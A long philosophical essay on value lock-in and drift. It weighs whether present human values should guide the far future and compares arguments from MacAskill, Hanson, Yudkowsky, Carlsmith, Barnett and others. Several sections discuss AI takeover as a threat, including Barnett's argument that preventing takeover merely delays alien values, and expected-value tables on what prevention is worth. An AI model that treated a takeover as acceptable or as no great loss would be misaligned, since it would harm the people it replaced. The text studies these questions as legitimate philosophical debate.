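MacAskill is cautiously hopeful about the values that will prevail, because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept this difference but deny that it supports optimism, because doing harm is much easier than doing good. Anyone with a car could quickly kill or injure many people in a crowded street, but hardly anyone could save as many lives as quickly. Living bodies, ecosystems and societies depend on many parts working together, so mistakes and side effects are more likely to damage them than to improve them. A terrible future could therefore come about even if nobody wanted it.

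Persson and Savulescu also grant that values could be locked in, but they doubt that concern for the far future will be among them. They say it would first have to become a leading ideal worldwide, and people care most about themselves, those close to them and the near future. Even MacAskill took a long time to accept longtermism. Persson and Savulescu propose making people less partial through moral enhancement, including by biological means. That would also deliberately change human values, and somebody would have to choose the direction.

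Their condition may be too strict, because an institution that dominated the world could impose an ideal that few people shared. That prospect is hardly reassuring, since people who seize absolute power are, in MacAskill's view, unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. They would also have less reason to reconsider their values, because nobody could make them listen to an opposing view.

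Trying to prevent bad lock-in has its own dangers. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making everything permanent. Persson and Savulescu take this to mean locking in tolerance, and they worry that a tolerant society would let intolerant movements grow until one of them won. Hanson worries that a central power strong enough to limit competition and protect a long period of reflection would also be strong enough to fix its own values. He thinks values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition. Both worries seem right, and they are hard to address together, because strengthening the central power would help it resist intolerant movements but also make it harder to remove.

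### One power or many

Competition could also end without a world government if any group could defend its territory against much stronger attackers. Conquest would then stop, and the original division of territory could last indefinitely. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because somebody eventually invented a way to overcome them. But if there were no important inventions left to make, an advantage that defenders held then might be permanent. He thinks star systems might be especially easy to defend.

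Easy defence would not prevent a race for unclaimed territory. Suppose two groups want a galaxy 2.5 million light years away that will belong to whoever arrives first. One travels at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and the other, which carries a few more comforts, travels at 98 per cent. The second group arrives about 26,000 years too late. While the frontier is open, Hanson's argument applies to anyone who puts other goals ahead of speed. Once it closes, groups can use their resources for what they value without losing them to faster rivals, which is the outcome Christiano's patient planners need.

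| Powers | Unclaimed territory | Defence | What happens to values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None that rivals can reach | Cheap, since no rival is strong | The ruler's values last if its machines stay loyal, and otherwise drift |
| Many | Plenty | Cheap | Groups that expand fastest gain most, until the territory runs out |
| Many | None | Cheap | Each group keeps its share and can preserve or change its own values |
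| Many | Plenty or none | Costly | Selection continues, and favours whatever helps groups to win wars |

Machine-enforced treaties could move the world from the last row to the one above it, if each side could check that the others' machines were loyal. Within each territory, however, selection could continue among the inhabitants unless they controlled reproduction or copied their values exactly. A group that kept its territory could also still decide to change its values.

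None of these conditions favours the values people hold now, and Tomasik thinks values may drift a long way before any civilisation fixes them. There may be much less time for drift if MacAskill is right that the race for star systems could begin soon after AGI. He calculates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. If governments auctioned the star systems instead, whoever was richest at the time could buy the most and might hold them for as long as the stars lasted.

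## Why should present values guide the future at all?

If people can claim whole galaxies soon after AGI arrives, those alive at the time might decide what happens there for billions of years. That power would not give them a reason to favour their own values. Anyone who wants present values to guide the future has to explain what is special about those values, since people in every other period have had values too.

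Defenders of present values have at least three answers. Yudkowsky argues that a future cut off from human values would contain almost nothing worth having. Another answer is that "our values" refers to a standard that stays the same however much people change. The philosophers G. A. Cohen and Samuel Scheffler offer a conservative answer, that people have reason to keep the valuable things they already have.

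### What a good future has to inherit

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that human value has many parts. The online entry *complexity of value* supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, freedom, adventure and honour. The list makes it hard to believe that people want only one thing. But it doesn't show that every item is essential, since a future without honour might still be very good.

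The argument therefore needs a further premise, that losing just one of certain values would ruin the rest. *Value is Fragile* gives two examples besides boredom. One mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Another makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this second mind is possible. He claims only that more than one loss could be this bad, not that every loss would be.

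The examples are persuasive partly because in each one a single mind controls everything. If many minds shared the future and each lacked something different, some might still have friendships and others make discoveries.

The next premise is that lost values would not come back by themselves. Yudkowsky argues that an efficient mind would not need boredom, because it would explore only as much as it needed to and then repeat the best thing it had found. He is replying to the objection that boredom evolved because it was useful, so any successful mind would have it.

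A simple model shows how little exploring that could be. Suppose a mind has a million days ahead of it. Each new experience has a random quality between 0 and 1, which the mind learns only by spending a day on it, and it can repeat any experience it has already tried. If its best experience so far scores *b*, one more trial raises that score by (1 − b)²/2 on average. A trial also costs about half a point, because an average experience is that much worse than a nearly perfect one. With *T* days left, exploring pays only while

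T × (1 − b)² / 2 > 1/2

With a million days left, trying new experiences stops being worthwhile once the best score passes 0.999. Finding an experience that good takes about 1,000 trials on average, and the mind would then repeat it for the remaining roughly 999,000 days. A mind that lived in a changing world, or could keep inventing better experiences, would explore for longer. Some curiosity may therefore be useful to almost any mind. But people want variety even when it is no longer useful, and nothing in the model would produce that desire.

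The last premise is that improvement needs a standard, and Yudkowsky thinks the relevant one exists only in human brains. He applies this to people who would rather let the future go its own way because they expect it to be strange and wonderful. Their desire for such a future is itself a human value, and a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would not share it.

The conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because Yudkowsky also wants people to pass on "metamorals", by which he seems to mean the standards they use to revise their morals. He judges worth by human standards throughout, and a sceptic who calls this circular has no other standards to judge by. If the premises are true, people alive now have a strong reason to care which values come later, but this doesn't give later people a reason to obey standards they don't share.

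### Does the argument prove too much?

Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* responds to the version of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. As he paraphrases it, knowing how selection or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in new conditions. For example, it would have been hard to predict that evolution would produce creatures that like ice cream, artificial sweeteners and sex with contraception. Hanson thinks this reasoning would "prove way too much". He divides future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", all of whom have changed. If nobody can predict what the larger group will want, the argument implies that the larger group will kill the smaller one and that neither will be happy.

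Some people answer that AI systems might change faster than human descendants would. Hanson replies that culture also changes people quickly, and he does not see why clock time should matter more than the number of events a creature lives through. Others answer that human desires are less pliable, which he doubts because culture changes people quickly.

He also disputes three of the book's claims. He expects joy and happiness to be common among minds. He thinks past selection or training probably reveals something about what minds later want. And he thinks people might influence their successors over a long period, by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, instead of losing all influence at the start.

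In comments on a copy of the post, Falk Lieder argues that evolution's surprises were fairly predictable, because animals have rough detectors for useful things such as food, and new products that resemble those things will set the detectors off. Erich Grunewald replies that this might explain ice cream but not poetry, chess or monasticism. Both seem right, since anyone could predict that new conditions would mislead some old desires, but nobody could have listed the pursuits that people would come to love. Most people today are glad to have poetry and chess, so a value nobody could predict can still be worth having.

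Hanson's charge should persuade only people who already believe that changed human descendants would be fine. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith supposes instead that, even without AI, people's values drift until the world they create is worthless from today's standpoint. He concludes that anyone who wants the future to have value would then need more control over it. So Yudkowsky's argument may count against more futures than he intended and still be sound.

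Yudkowsky could also answer that human descendants would inherit human brains, and that most of what matters would be inherited with those brains. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares do believe this and consider culture minor compared with DNA. But this answer would no longer apply once people could redesign their brains.

Hanson makes a different case for changed descendants in the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He says that for at least ten thousand years, people have passed on through culture most of what shapes their behaviour. He argues that machines that learned laughter, love, music and law from people would therefore be humanity's descendants, and that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones.

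That is a poor reason to favour them, because selection can favour things that people have good reason to hate. On Hanson's own account, it could eliminate everyone willing to build a bridge for the good of civilisation. He also reassures readers by listing the human traits that machines will inherit, which is reassuring only if inheritance matters.

Hanson has his own standard for judging futures, which is whether those living in them find their lives valuable. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, a recorded conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he says that if humanity died out, he would take comfort in knowing that aliens existed who found their lives valuable. He compares this to islanders who see lava coming towards them and remember that people live on another island. This standard is much easier to meet than Yudkowsky's list. A contented mind that repeated one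 experience forever might meet it.

### A standard that stays the same

The second defence of present values is that later changes of mind are irrelevant. On this view, "our values" refers to particular standards in the way that "a metre" refers to a particular length. If everyone began to use the word "metre" for half that length, Mount Everest would not become taller. Similarly, if everyone came to enjoy cruelty, it would not become good by the standards that "our values" refers to now. Such a future would be bad because it had moved away from what those standards favour, regardless of how that had happened or whether anyone was left to object.

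In symbols, the fixed view scores a future *o* as

score(o) = U_now(o)

where U_now is the ranking that present people's values give. The alternative is to let whoever lives in each future judge it:

score(o) = U_o(o)

where U_o is the ranking of the people who live in *o*. But changing what people want can be easier than giving them what they want. Suppose everyone in some future wants only to count grains of sand, and they have plenty of sand. If each U_o runs from 0 for the worst that its holders can imagine to 1 for the best, that future gets a perfect score. Hardly anyone who says that later people should decide for themselves has this in mind.

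The fixed view still counts what later people want. Most people now care whether others are happy and can run their own lives, so U_now would rank a future in which people get what they want above an otherwise similar one in which they don't. However, it would assign little value to satisfying wants that someone had engineered to be easy to satisfy.

This view explains what people mean when they say the future should go well by "our values", but it doesn't show that those values should guide the future. A Greek in 400 BC could have used the same phrase for his own standards, and so could a torturer. People alive today also disagree about values, which the word "our" obscures. To exclude present mistakes, the standard would have to consist of the values people would hold after reflection, and those are a single fixed standard only if reflection yields one answer.

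### Keeping what already exists

Both of these defences treat values as rankings of whole futures, whereas conservatives about value begin with particular things. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. He was a Marxist, so this conservatism is not party-political. He thinks a person can value something as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and not just for the amount of value it contains. He also thinks people should accept some things as given instead of trying to reshape everything.

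Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, restates Cohen's view as the principle that people have reason to preserve an existing thing that is valuable for more than its consequences, even when they could replace it with something of equal or greater value. Someone who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as if it mattered only for the beauty it holds.

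Nebel finds cases that Cohen's principle handles badly. Nobody has a reason to keep a sandcastle for ever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. The principle also fails to support reversing changes. Nebel imagines that All Souls College in Oxford turns into a Christian rock label, and that people could still reverse the change. If the label has some value of its own, the principle gives people a reason to keep it as it is and no reason to restore the college.

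This is a serious weakness in a defence of present values. If values changed, new institutions and customs would form around the new values, and any that had some worth would then have the same protection that present things have now.

Scheffler bases the reason to preserve things on people's attachments. As Nebel explains his view, valuing something involves attachment, attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist yet. Attachment therefore gives people a reason to keep what they value but no reason to favor a replacement. If All Souls did become a record label, its admirers would have a reason to restore the college for as long as they remained attached to it. But if they grew attached to the label, that reason would weaken and they would gain a reason to keep the label.

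Nebel objects that people also have reasons to preserve things they don't value themselves. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but thinks it would be wrong to let either disappear if he could easily prevent it. On his own principle, people have reason to preserve something if it is worth caring about for its own sake and preservation is good for it. This applies to a person or a friendship but not to the Nazi Party, because nobody should care about the party for its own sake, even if survival might be good for it.

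Nebel's principle is more convincing when applied to people than to values. A person can be better or worse off, but it is hard to see what would be good for a commitment to honesty. Keeping valuable things is also different from keeping the values that make people cherish them, since a museum could preserve all its paintings even if nobody cared about art.

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that people's present attachments give them reasons to want humanity to continue and flourish. Greaves, in her review of the book, describes four such reasons: people love humanity, many of their projects depend on others continuing them, they want singing, friendship and jokes to survive, and present and future people depend on each other. The third reason comes closest to supporting the view that present values should guide the future, because those activities would probably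 not last if nobody cared about them.

Greaves objects that Scheffler mostly describes what people care about without showing why they should. Someone who asks why future generations matter could equally ask why anyone should love humanity. She thinks future people's welfare matters anyway, and that decent people care about future generations because they recognise this.

To show how much people care about later generations, Scheffler cites *The Children of Men*, a novel by P. D. James in which humans can no longer reproduce. This prospect horrifies people much more than the fact that everyone now alive will die, so he concluded in an earlier book that the existence of later generations matters more to them than their own survival. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, finds a fallacy in this argument. If a traveller crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water,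 losing the apples would be a nuisance, and then losing the oranges would be fatal. But if the oranges had gone first, losing them would have been the nuisance, so the example doesn't show that the oranges mattered more. In the same way, the end of reproduction may horrify people so much because everyone now alive will die too.

It is also unclear from the horror what kind of successors people want. In the conversation with Callard, Hanson imagines a family that has run a grocery for ten generations until the children decide to write software instead. Some parents in the past might have disowned them. Most people would find disowning them absurd, but might feel differently if the children had become committed Nazis. Hanson says that readers of *The Age of Em* draw the line in different places, and that some would rather everything ended than have such descendants.

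Cohen's principle cannot settle where to draw the line, because he does not say how much weight the bias deserves. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say. A review of Cohen's collected essays, *Finding Oneself in the Other*, also describes the bias as not absolute.

Over a million years, even a strong bias of this kind might preserve very little. Suppose people replace a practice only when the new one is at least 20 per cent better, and such an improvement appears every 10,000 years. After a million years they will have made 100 replacements. The last practice will be about 80 million times as good as the first by their measure (1.2¹⁰⁰), and it may keep nothing of the first. To prevent this, the bias would have to rule out replacement no matter how large the gain, which Cohen does not propose.

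The bias may not require a separate principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, says that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. A replica of an old cathedral would then be worth less than the original because it lacks the original's history. But new things acquire histories too, so counting history as valuable would not favour the present for ever.

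### Giving every preference equal weight

Preference utilitarianism is the view that people should satisfy preferences as fully as possible, whoever has them. On this view, a preference counts equally whether its holder lives now or in a million years. Greaves gives 10¹⁶ as a fairly conservative estimate of the expected number of future people. If each of them counted as much as each of the roughly eight billion people alive today, present people would have less than a millionth of the total weight.

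Counting this way is plausible when nothing we do now will change who lives in the future or what they prefer. If a nuclear waste dump would poison people in the year 5000, their wish not to be ill should count as much as anyone's. It works much less well when we are choosing which preferences future people will have. Adding up preferences could then favour the world of contented sand-counters over one in which people want love and knowledge and get most of what they want. The eight billion people alive today might find this appalling, but the preferences of 10¹⁶ satisfied sand-counters would outweigh theirs.

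A preference utilitarian could avoid this by giving no credit for creating new preferences just to satisfy them. But she would then need some other way to choose between futures with different populations, and equal weight would no longer be enough.

Greaves defends a broadly utilitarian account that gives equal weight to each person's well-being, which may differ from getting what they want. Because so many people may live in the future, even small effects on their well-being matter. By her reckoning, lowering every future person's well-being by 0.00001 per cent would be about as bad as wiping out a tenth of the population throughout the next century. But to work out what would lower future people's well-being, people now have to decide what well-being is. If it includes friendship and knowledge, the sand-counters lack part of it even if they feel satisfied.

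People also value equal treatment now, though many earlier societies did not. Descendants who cared only about their own clan might abandon it. Someone who gives later people's preferences equal weight out of fairness is therefore still relying on a present value.

### Should descendants choose for themselves?

Quillette summarises Hanson's essay as a call to free artificial descendants to "choose what they will become". The demand seems fair, since people today would resent a Roman who had made that choice for them. But nobody can choose without values, and descendants' first values must come from somewhere. If parents and designers don't try to influence those values, selection, fashion or accident will still shape them, and descendants will have had no more say in the result.

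Carlsmith argues that influencing who comes to exist differs from controlling someone who already exists. In one example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it to another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Sally would have objected, but nobody has brainwashed her, because she never existed.

The example answers the complaint against influencing descendants' starting values, but it doesn't support controlling their minds afterwards. If Bill later doubted his duties and a machine altered his brain to stop him, he would have the same complaint Sally would have had if someone had altered hers. Parents draw a similar distinction when they teach a child to be honest but don't expect to choose her opinions when she is forty.

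### Do old desires lose their authority?

Most of the future will happen after everyone alive today has died, and people may change their minds even before then. Within a single life, past desires often seem to stop giving people reasons to act. A woman who wanted to live in a tree house when she was ten has no reason to move into one at forty if she no longer wants to. Nebel says something similar about attachments, that people need not stay loyal forever to what they first valued if they and the world change greatly.

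Some desires, though, do not depend on the person continuing to have them. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished these from desires that are conditional on their own persistence. The girl wanted a tree house only for as long as she would enjoy it. But suppose she also wanted the wood behind her home to survive, for the sake of the animals in it. She would not have thought it fine to cut down the wood once she stopped caring. If someone had offered her a way to protect it permanently, she would have had a good reason to accept, even if she had known she would lose interest.

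At forty, she may see no reason to honour the old wish just because it was once hers. Any reason she has to save the wood comes from the animals or from what she cares about now. Terminal values are mostly like the wish about the wood. People who hate cruelty want to prevent it even if they will later stop hating it. They can reasonably try to influence a future in which nobody agrees with them, but the people who live then can reasonably ask why they should go along with it.

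A later generation has even less reason than the woman to defer to an earlier wish, since she at least had the wish herself. Societies follow some wishes of the dead, such as those in wills, but they do so under laws that living people keep in force and can repeal. A value lock-in would remove that power, so it needs a stronger justification than the fact that somebody once wanted it.

### Are people glad that the Greeks did not fix their values?

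Hanson lists modern attitudes that would upset an ancient visitor. Hardly anyone today wishes that the ancient Greeks had prevented these attitudes from developing, so it would seem hypocritical to welcome past changes in values and then forbid further ones.

Callard adds that ancient people could not have foreseen what their descendants would gain by giving up some of their deepest attachments, such as small communities and the expectation that every man would fight in a war. She expects later changes to bring gains that are just as hard to foresee. Hanson points out that the past gains are clear from a modern point of view, but that the ancients might not have seen them as gains at all. This concession matters because the appeal to ancestors relies on the judgment of people who came later.

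He illustrates the difference with the transporter in *Star Trek*, which destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He says that when people imagine being about to enter the machine, about half think the person who comes out will be them, but when they imagine having just stepped out, everyone agrees that the person who went in was them. Callard thinks this makes sense because people know more when they look back. That may be part of the reason, but the traveller who steps out would also find it very uncomfortable to deny being the person who stepped in.

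Carlsmith argues that whether later people are glad is a bad test, because nearly anyone would be glad that the process that created them didn't produce someone with different values instead. If people made the terrible mistake of filling the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad that nobody had interfered. Modern gratitude to the Greeks is no better evidence. Carlsmith also wonders how hard the Greeks tried to shape the future, and how far they succeeded.

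He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make later values more Greek. One traditional answer is that they would. On this view, if someone explained to Aristotle why nobody is by nature another person's property, he would come to agree. If he had prevented abolition, he would therefore have made a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily accept this defence of change, because he denies that reasoning was the main cause of past change. In his view, the Greeks might stay horrified by modern values however long they reflected. If so, Carlsmith replies, following their example would mean accepting a future that would horrify present people even on full reflection, and he asks why that would be good. He also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be, even leaving aside modern wealth.

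The two tests give different results for changes like these:

| Change | Are the later holders glad? | Would the earlier holders be glad on reflection? |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery ends, and its old defenders would have accepted the arguments against it | Yes | Yes |
| Slavery ends, but an aristocrat who prized mastery would never have accepted it | Yes | No |
| A free society gradually returns to slavery | Yes, at least the masters | No |
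| Someone creates beings who want as much suffering as possible | Yes | No |

The later holders are glad in every row. Carlsmith's test still separates the first row from the last two, as people who worry about value drift want. The test also supports leaving room for endorsed change, and Carlsmith says that trying to prevent a worthless future does not mean locking in one's specific values now. A ruler who permanently outlawed every moral opinion that was unpopular in 2026 would fail the test if enough thought would have persuaded him of some of those opinions. So would an ancient Greek who made slavery permanent when he could have come to see that it was wrong.

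By the same test, people now would have a reason to try to change the future if they would be horrified, on reflection, by what their descendants were likely to become. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling later people's values and thinks this unease should be taken seriously, since attempts to do so can go badly wrong.

The aristocrat is a harder case for the test, which implies that he would have been right, by his own standards, to prevent abolition. His slaves could have approved of abolition without any reflection, so "the Greeks" would not have given one answer. People today may be in the aristocrat's position on some question without knowing it. Someone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to leave room for changes that she does not expect to endorse, especially where the people or animals she may be wronging have no say.

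## If values will change anyway, is it still worth preserving present ones?

Someone who tries to preserve her values is wasting her time if they will disappear whatever she does, even if she has good reasons to want them to last. Barnett makes this objection in the discussion under *Saying the quiet part out loud*. The post considers a selfish strategy for timing AGI, which is to develop it as carefully as possible but still soon enough to save the post's author and the people close to him from dying. One commenter replies that his own lifespan matters little when every later generation is at stake.

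Barnett replies that people who say more than 10⁵⁰ future lives are at stake usually assume a value lock-in, after which civilisation settles the reachable universe. Without a lock-in, he argues, values will keep changing even if the first powerful AI systems share human values, and something with other values will eventually settle the stars. Giving those first systems human values "would merely delay the arrival of a regime of alien values". He suspects that lock-in seemed more likely when people expected a single AI to rule forever with no real rivals and one unchanging goal. He doubts both that one AI would rule unrivalled and that its goal would never change.

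Barnett concludes that if preventing an AI takeover only postpones the loss of present values, its benefit is comparable to that of ordinary advances, such as a cure for ageing. Delaying AI to make it safer might then do more harm than good, because billions of people could die waiting for the cure. He accepts that preventing a takeover could still be very important, but not important enough to outweigh everything else.

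### The child and the car

In one reply, Alice is ten and about to be hit by a car. She wants to get out of the way so she can live the rest of her life. Bob tells her he wouldn't say her life is at stake, because in 20 years she will have a career, a new home and different values.

Barnett answers that this treats future value change as a kind of growing up, which most people accept. He is comparing two very bad outcomes, so the analogy works only if extreme change is unlikely. Ben Pace posted a second version, in which Bob says that Alice will probably die of something else anyway, such as cancer or choking on an olive. Barnett replies that Alice should be 90 in this version, because a painless death now is not extremely bad for someone who will very probably die within a few years.

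Whether humanity is more like the child or the old woman depends on how we measure the delay. If present values would otherwise last another 10,000 years out of a million, losing them now is like losing about ten months of an 80-year life. But few people would call 10,000 years a short delay, since it is twice as long as all of written history.

Another reply is that cultural change doesn't belong in the same category as murder by an alien species. People who come to want different things as they get richer change through a very different process from AI systems that learn to predict text or raise share prices and then overthrow humanity. Barnett answers that value change includes much more than cultural change. Species have replaced each other throughout the history of life, and he sees no reason to expect later changes to be gentle just because the first generation of AI systems is friendly.

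The reply combines two differences that matter separately. The first is that a violent takeover would kill people who are alive now, which would be terrible whatever values came afterwards. A commenter under *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* mocks the futility argument for overlooking this, saying that if nobody can ensure that human civilisation keeps our values, "we should be pretty ok with being murdered by SquiggleBots". The second is where the new values come from. Values that grow out of human ones may keep more of what people care about, but after enough time they could end up just as far from present values.

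In a third group of replies, commenters question whether values would keep changing at all. Suppose AI systems controlled most of the computing power and weapons and wanted human values to stay within certain limits. They could step in whenever people's values moved too far, whether there was one such system or twenty, provided they all wanted the same thing. Barnett says that values change wherever there is variation and selection, as they did before humans existed. One commenter cannot see how this tendency would prevail against the wishes of "one or more nearby gpu clusters".

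That answer assumes that the guards would keep their own goals, which is what Barnett doubts. But it does reveal a gap in his argument. He treats preventing a takeover and preventing later drift as separate problems, when AI systems that shared human values might be the best means of preventing drift. In that case, a takeover would make humanity lose its best chance of making its values permanent, as well as a few thousand years. Barnett is wary of such a solution because a strict, permanent global regime to stop every kind of evolution might be worse than the drift it prevented.

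### What would a delay be worth?

If preserving present values let them guide the future for 10,000 years on average before they drifted away, they would guide about 1 per cent of a million years. Changes that those values endorse need not end their influence. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill includes values that come with a procedure for revising them among those that could persist.

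Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that they become permanent. Their expected duration is

0.95 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 59,500 years

and 50,000 of those years come from the 5 per cent chance. Raising that chance to 6 per cent would add 9,900 years, slightly more than doubling the ordinary duration from 10,000 years to 20,000 would.

So far, a year after drift counts for nothing. If it keeps 30 per cent of the value of a year under present values, the expected total becomes

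59,500 + 0.3 × (1,000,000 − 59,500) ≈ 342,000

year-equivalents, where a year under present values counts as one. To find the benefit of preventing a takeover, we also have to subtract whatever the future would have been worth after one:

| Chance that present values become permanent | Drift and takeover both leave nothing | Drift leaves 30%, takeover leaves nothing | Drift and takeover both leave 30% |
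|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 307,000 | 7,000 |
| 1% | 19,900 | 314,000 | 14,000 |
| 5% | 59,500 | 342,000 | 42,000 |
| 20% | 208,000 | 446,000 | 146,000 |

Every total in the middle column includes 300,000 that comes from assuming a drifted human future would keep something of value and a takeover would keep nothing. That assumption accounts for most of the 342,000 figure. If takeover and drift left equally little, the chance of permanence would matter most. If years after a takeover were worth 35 per cent and drifted human years only 30 per cent, preventing the takeover would lose about 8,000 year-equivalents.

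So Barnett's argument requires both that lock-in is very unlikely and that drift leads to an outcome about as bad as a takeover. Hanson roughly accepts both premises. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he doubts that any power could hold its values stable forever. He also doesn't expect AI descendants to be much worse than changed human ones. That would put him near the top right of the table, where preventing a takeover is worth about a fiftieth of the 342,000.

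The table counts every year equally, which probably understates the importance of permanence. Most of Barnett's 10⁵⁰ lives would be lived after people had spread across the universe. If the population grew by the same amount every year until it was far larger than today's, the first 10,000 years would contain only about one ten-thousandth of all the lives in a million years. If futures in which values had drifted were worth nothing, the 5 per cent chance of permanence would then account for more than 99 per cent of the expected benefit.

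Barnett's comparison with curing ageing also depends on these assumptions. Suppose the population stays at eight billion, and each year of delay deprives 40 million people of a further 1,000 years of life, or 40 billion years of life altogether. If present values last only 10,000 years and everything after them is worthless, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point saves 800 billion years of life, which would justify a delay of 20 years. On the assumptions behind the 342,000 figure, the justified delay is about 680 years. Barnett is right that the two aims are comparable on his premises, but even then a moderate delay could be worthwhile.

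These calculations also assume that people know which actions would preserve their values. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines the objection that effects on the very distant future are so hard to predict that near-term effects mostly determine the value of what people do now. Suppose a campaign will change the chance of permanence by one percentage point, but its organisers are only 51 per cent sure that the change will be an increase. If futures in which values have drifted are worth nothing, the expected benefit falls from 9,900 years to about 200.

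### Four readings of the record

Human values have changed a great deal in their details but probably much less in their most general features. People who agree on this can still disagree about what it implies for preserving present values.

An optimist may conclude that the core values are robust. If affection, fairness and curiosity survived the move to farms and then to factories without deliberate protection, they may not need it now. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi measures how tractable a risk is by how many percentage points the best reasonable effort would cut from its probability, compared with doing nothing. If core values have a 90 per cent chance of lasting anyway, effort can add at most ten percentage points.

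But if present values are robust, we have more reason to worry about a takeover. If they had a 90 per cent chance of lasting the whole million years, their expected duration would be 901,000 years, and a takeover could destroy all of it. If people will keep their values when left alone, there is less reason to control culture and more reason to stop a takeover from replacing those people, so the optimist's reading doesn't support Barnett.

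A pessimist may say that values stayed close together only because brains were alike, genes changed slowly and people could not rewrite their own desires. Technology could remove those limits, in which case past stability is weak evidence about the future. MacAskill argues that technology could also make values more stable by removing the things that have kept them changing: people have died, failed to pass on their exact values and left behind institutions that stopped representing them.

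A society's values could change a great deal while its members were each choosing which of their own values to fix permanently. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could ever change his mind. Political extremists might prove their loyalty by making their support for a party irrevocable, and ordinary people might face pressure to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever views their community condemns.

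Assadi adds that present conditions may be protecting practices that could not survive stronger competition. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules might make their economies more competitive. They can keep such rules partly because people are far richer than they need to be to survive. Technology also changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the practices best suited to any one stage. If growth stops and population catches up with resources, both protections will disappear, so modern values may be less secure than they look.

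On the pessimist's reading, efforts to preserve values matter most before the limits disappear. In 1787 John Adams predicted that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years. MacAskill thinks Adams and the other American founders could have influence for even longer. Their liberal values have survived in modified form for about 250 years, and if AGI systems came to enforce institutions based on them, the founders would have shaped the very long-term future. Their values would only have had to survive until a technology could preserve them.

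People who worry mainly about AI may prefer a third reading, on which human descendants would change but stay closer to us than artificial successors would. Hanson sees no reason for people who fear value drift to focus especially on AI, since human culture is already so flexible and AI systems will at first take over social roles that humans once held, or similar ones. Garfinkel quotes this argument but disagrees, because he thinks human biology creates very strong biases towards certain values, if not hard limits, and AI systems need not share them. He therefore considers AI a natural focus for anyone who fears that future agents will have very different and bad values.

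This third reading justifies giving drifted human futures 30 per cent and takeovers nothing. But the expected total reaches 342,000 only if the biological bias lasts a million years. If people instead redesign their brains 10,000 years after their values first drift, and the future is worthless from then on, the total falls to about 62,000, hardly more than the 59,500 from present values alone. So a person cannot consistently rely on human biology to keep descendants' values close to present ones while also expecting technology to remove biology's influence soon.

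MacAskill raises the further difficulty that futures under human direction may vary dramatically in value, even if they resemble each other more than any resembles a future under AI. Humans could direct either a permanent dictatorship or a free society, and someone who prevented an AI takeover without caring which of them followed could lose most of what she was trying to save.

The last reading is that the record is too short to support any of the others. This seems right, since five thousand years of writing cannot show whether values drift freely or something keeps pulling them back. But that doesn't mean people should act as though present values will soon vanish. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad, explains why, using the example of human survival. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which another economist,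 Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. If the two estimates are equally credible, the lower one matters more in the long run, because most of the futures in which humanity survives for long are ones in which the risk was low.

The same reasoning applies to values. If present values are equally likely to last 1,000 years on average or 100,000, their expected duration is 50,500 years, and 99 per cent of that comes from the longer estimate. Calculating the duration from the average of the two yearly rates of loss would give only about 2,000 years. Not knowing how fast values change is therefore a reason to take long survival seriously, for bad values as well as good ones. A cruel creed that might last 100,000 years deserves far more attention than its average rate of loss suggests.

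### A worse future and a less chosen one

People who fear "losing control of the future" may fear that it will be worse or that people will have less freedom to choose it. Garfinkel treats these as separate questions. He thinks AI could bring changes that are much worse by present standards than farming was by foragers' standards. But foragers did not choose farming, and he says no generation really gets to choose the future while competition is strong or values drift substantially at random.

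Assadi, whose research Garfinkel supervised, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land, so they could support larger populations and usually won fights over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or start farming. The biologist Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history, because early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody decided to make the switch.

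His definition leaves open whether an evolutionary future is good or bad. Most people today are richer and live longer than nearly everyone before them, partly because of competition that nobody planned. A future chosen by a cruel dictator could be far worse than an evolutionary one. But fitness and goodness are different properties, so it would be a strange coincidence if competition always produced the best outcome.

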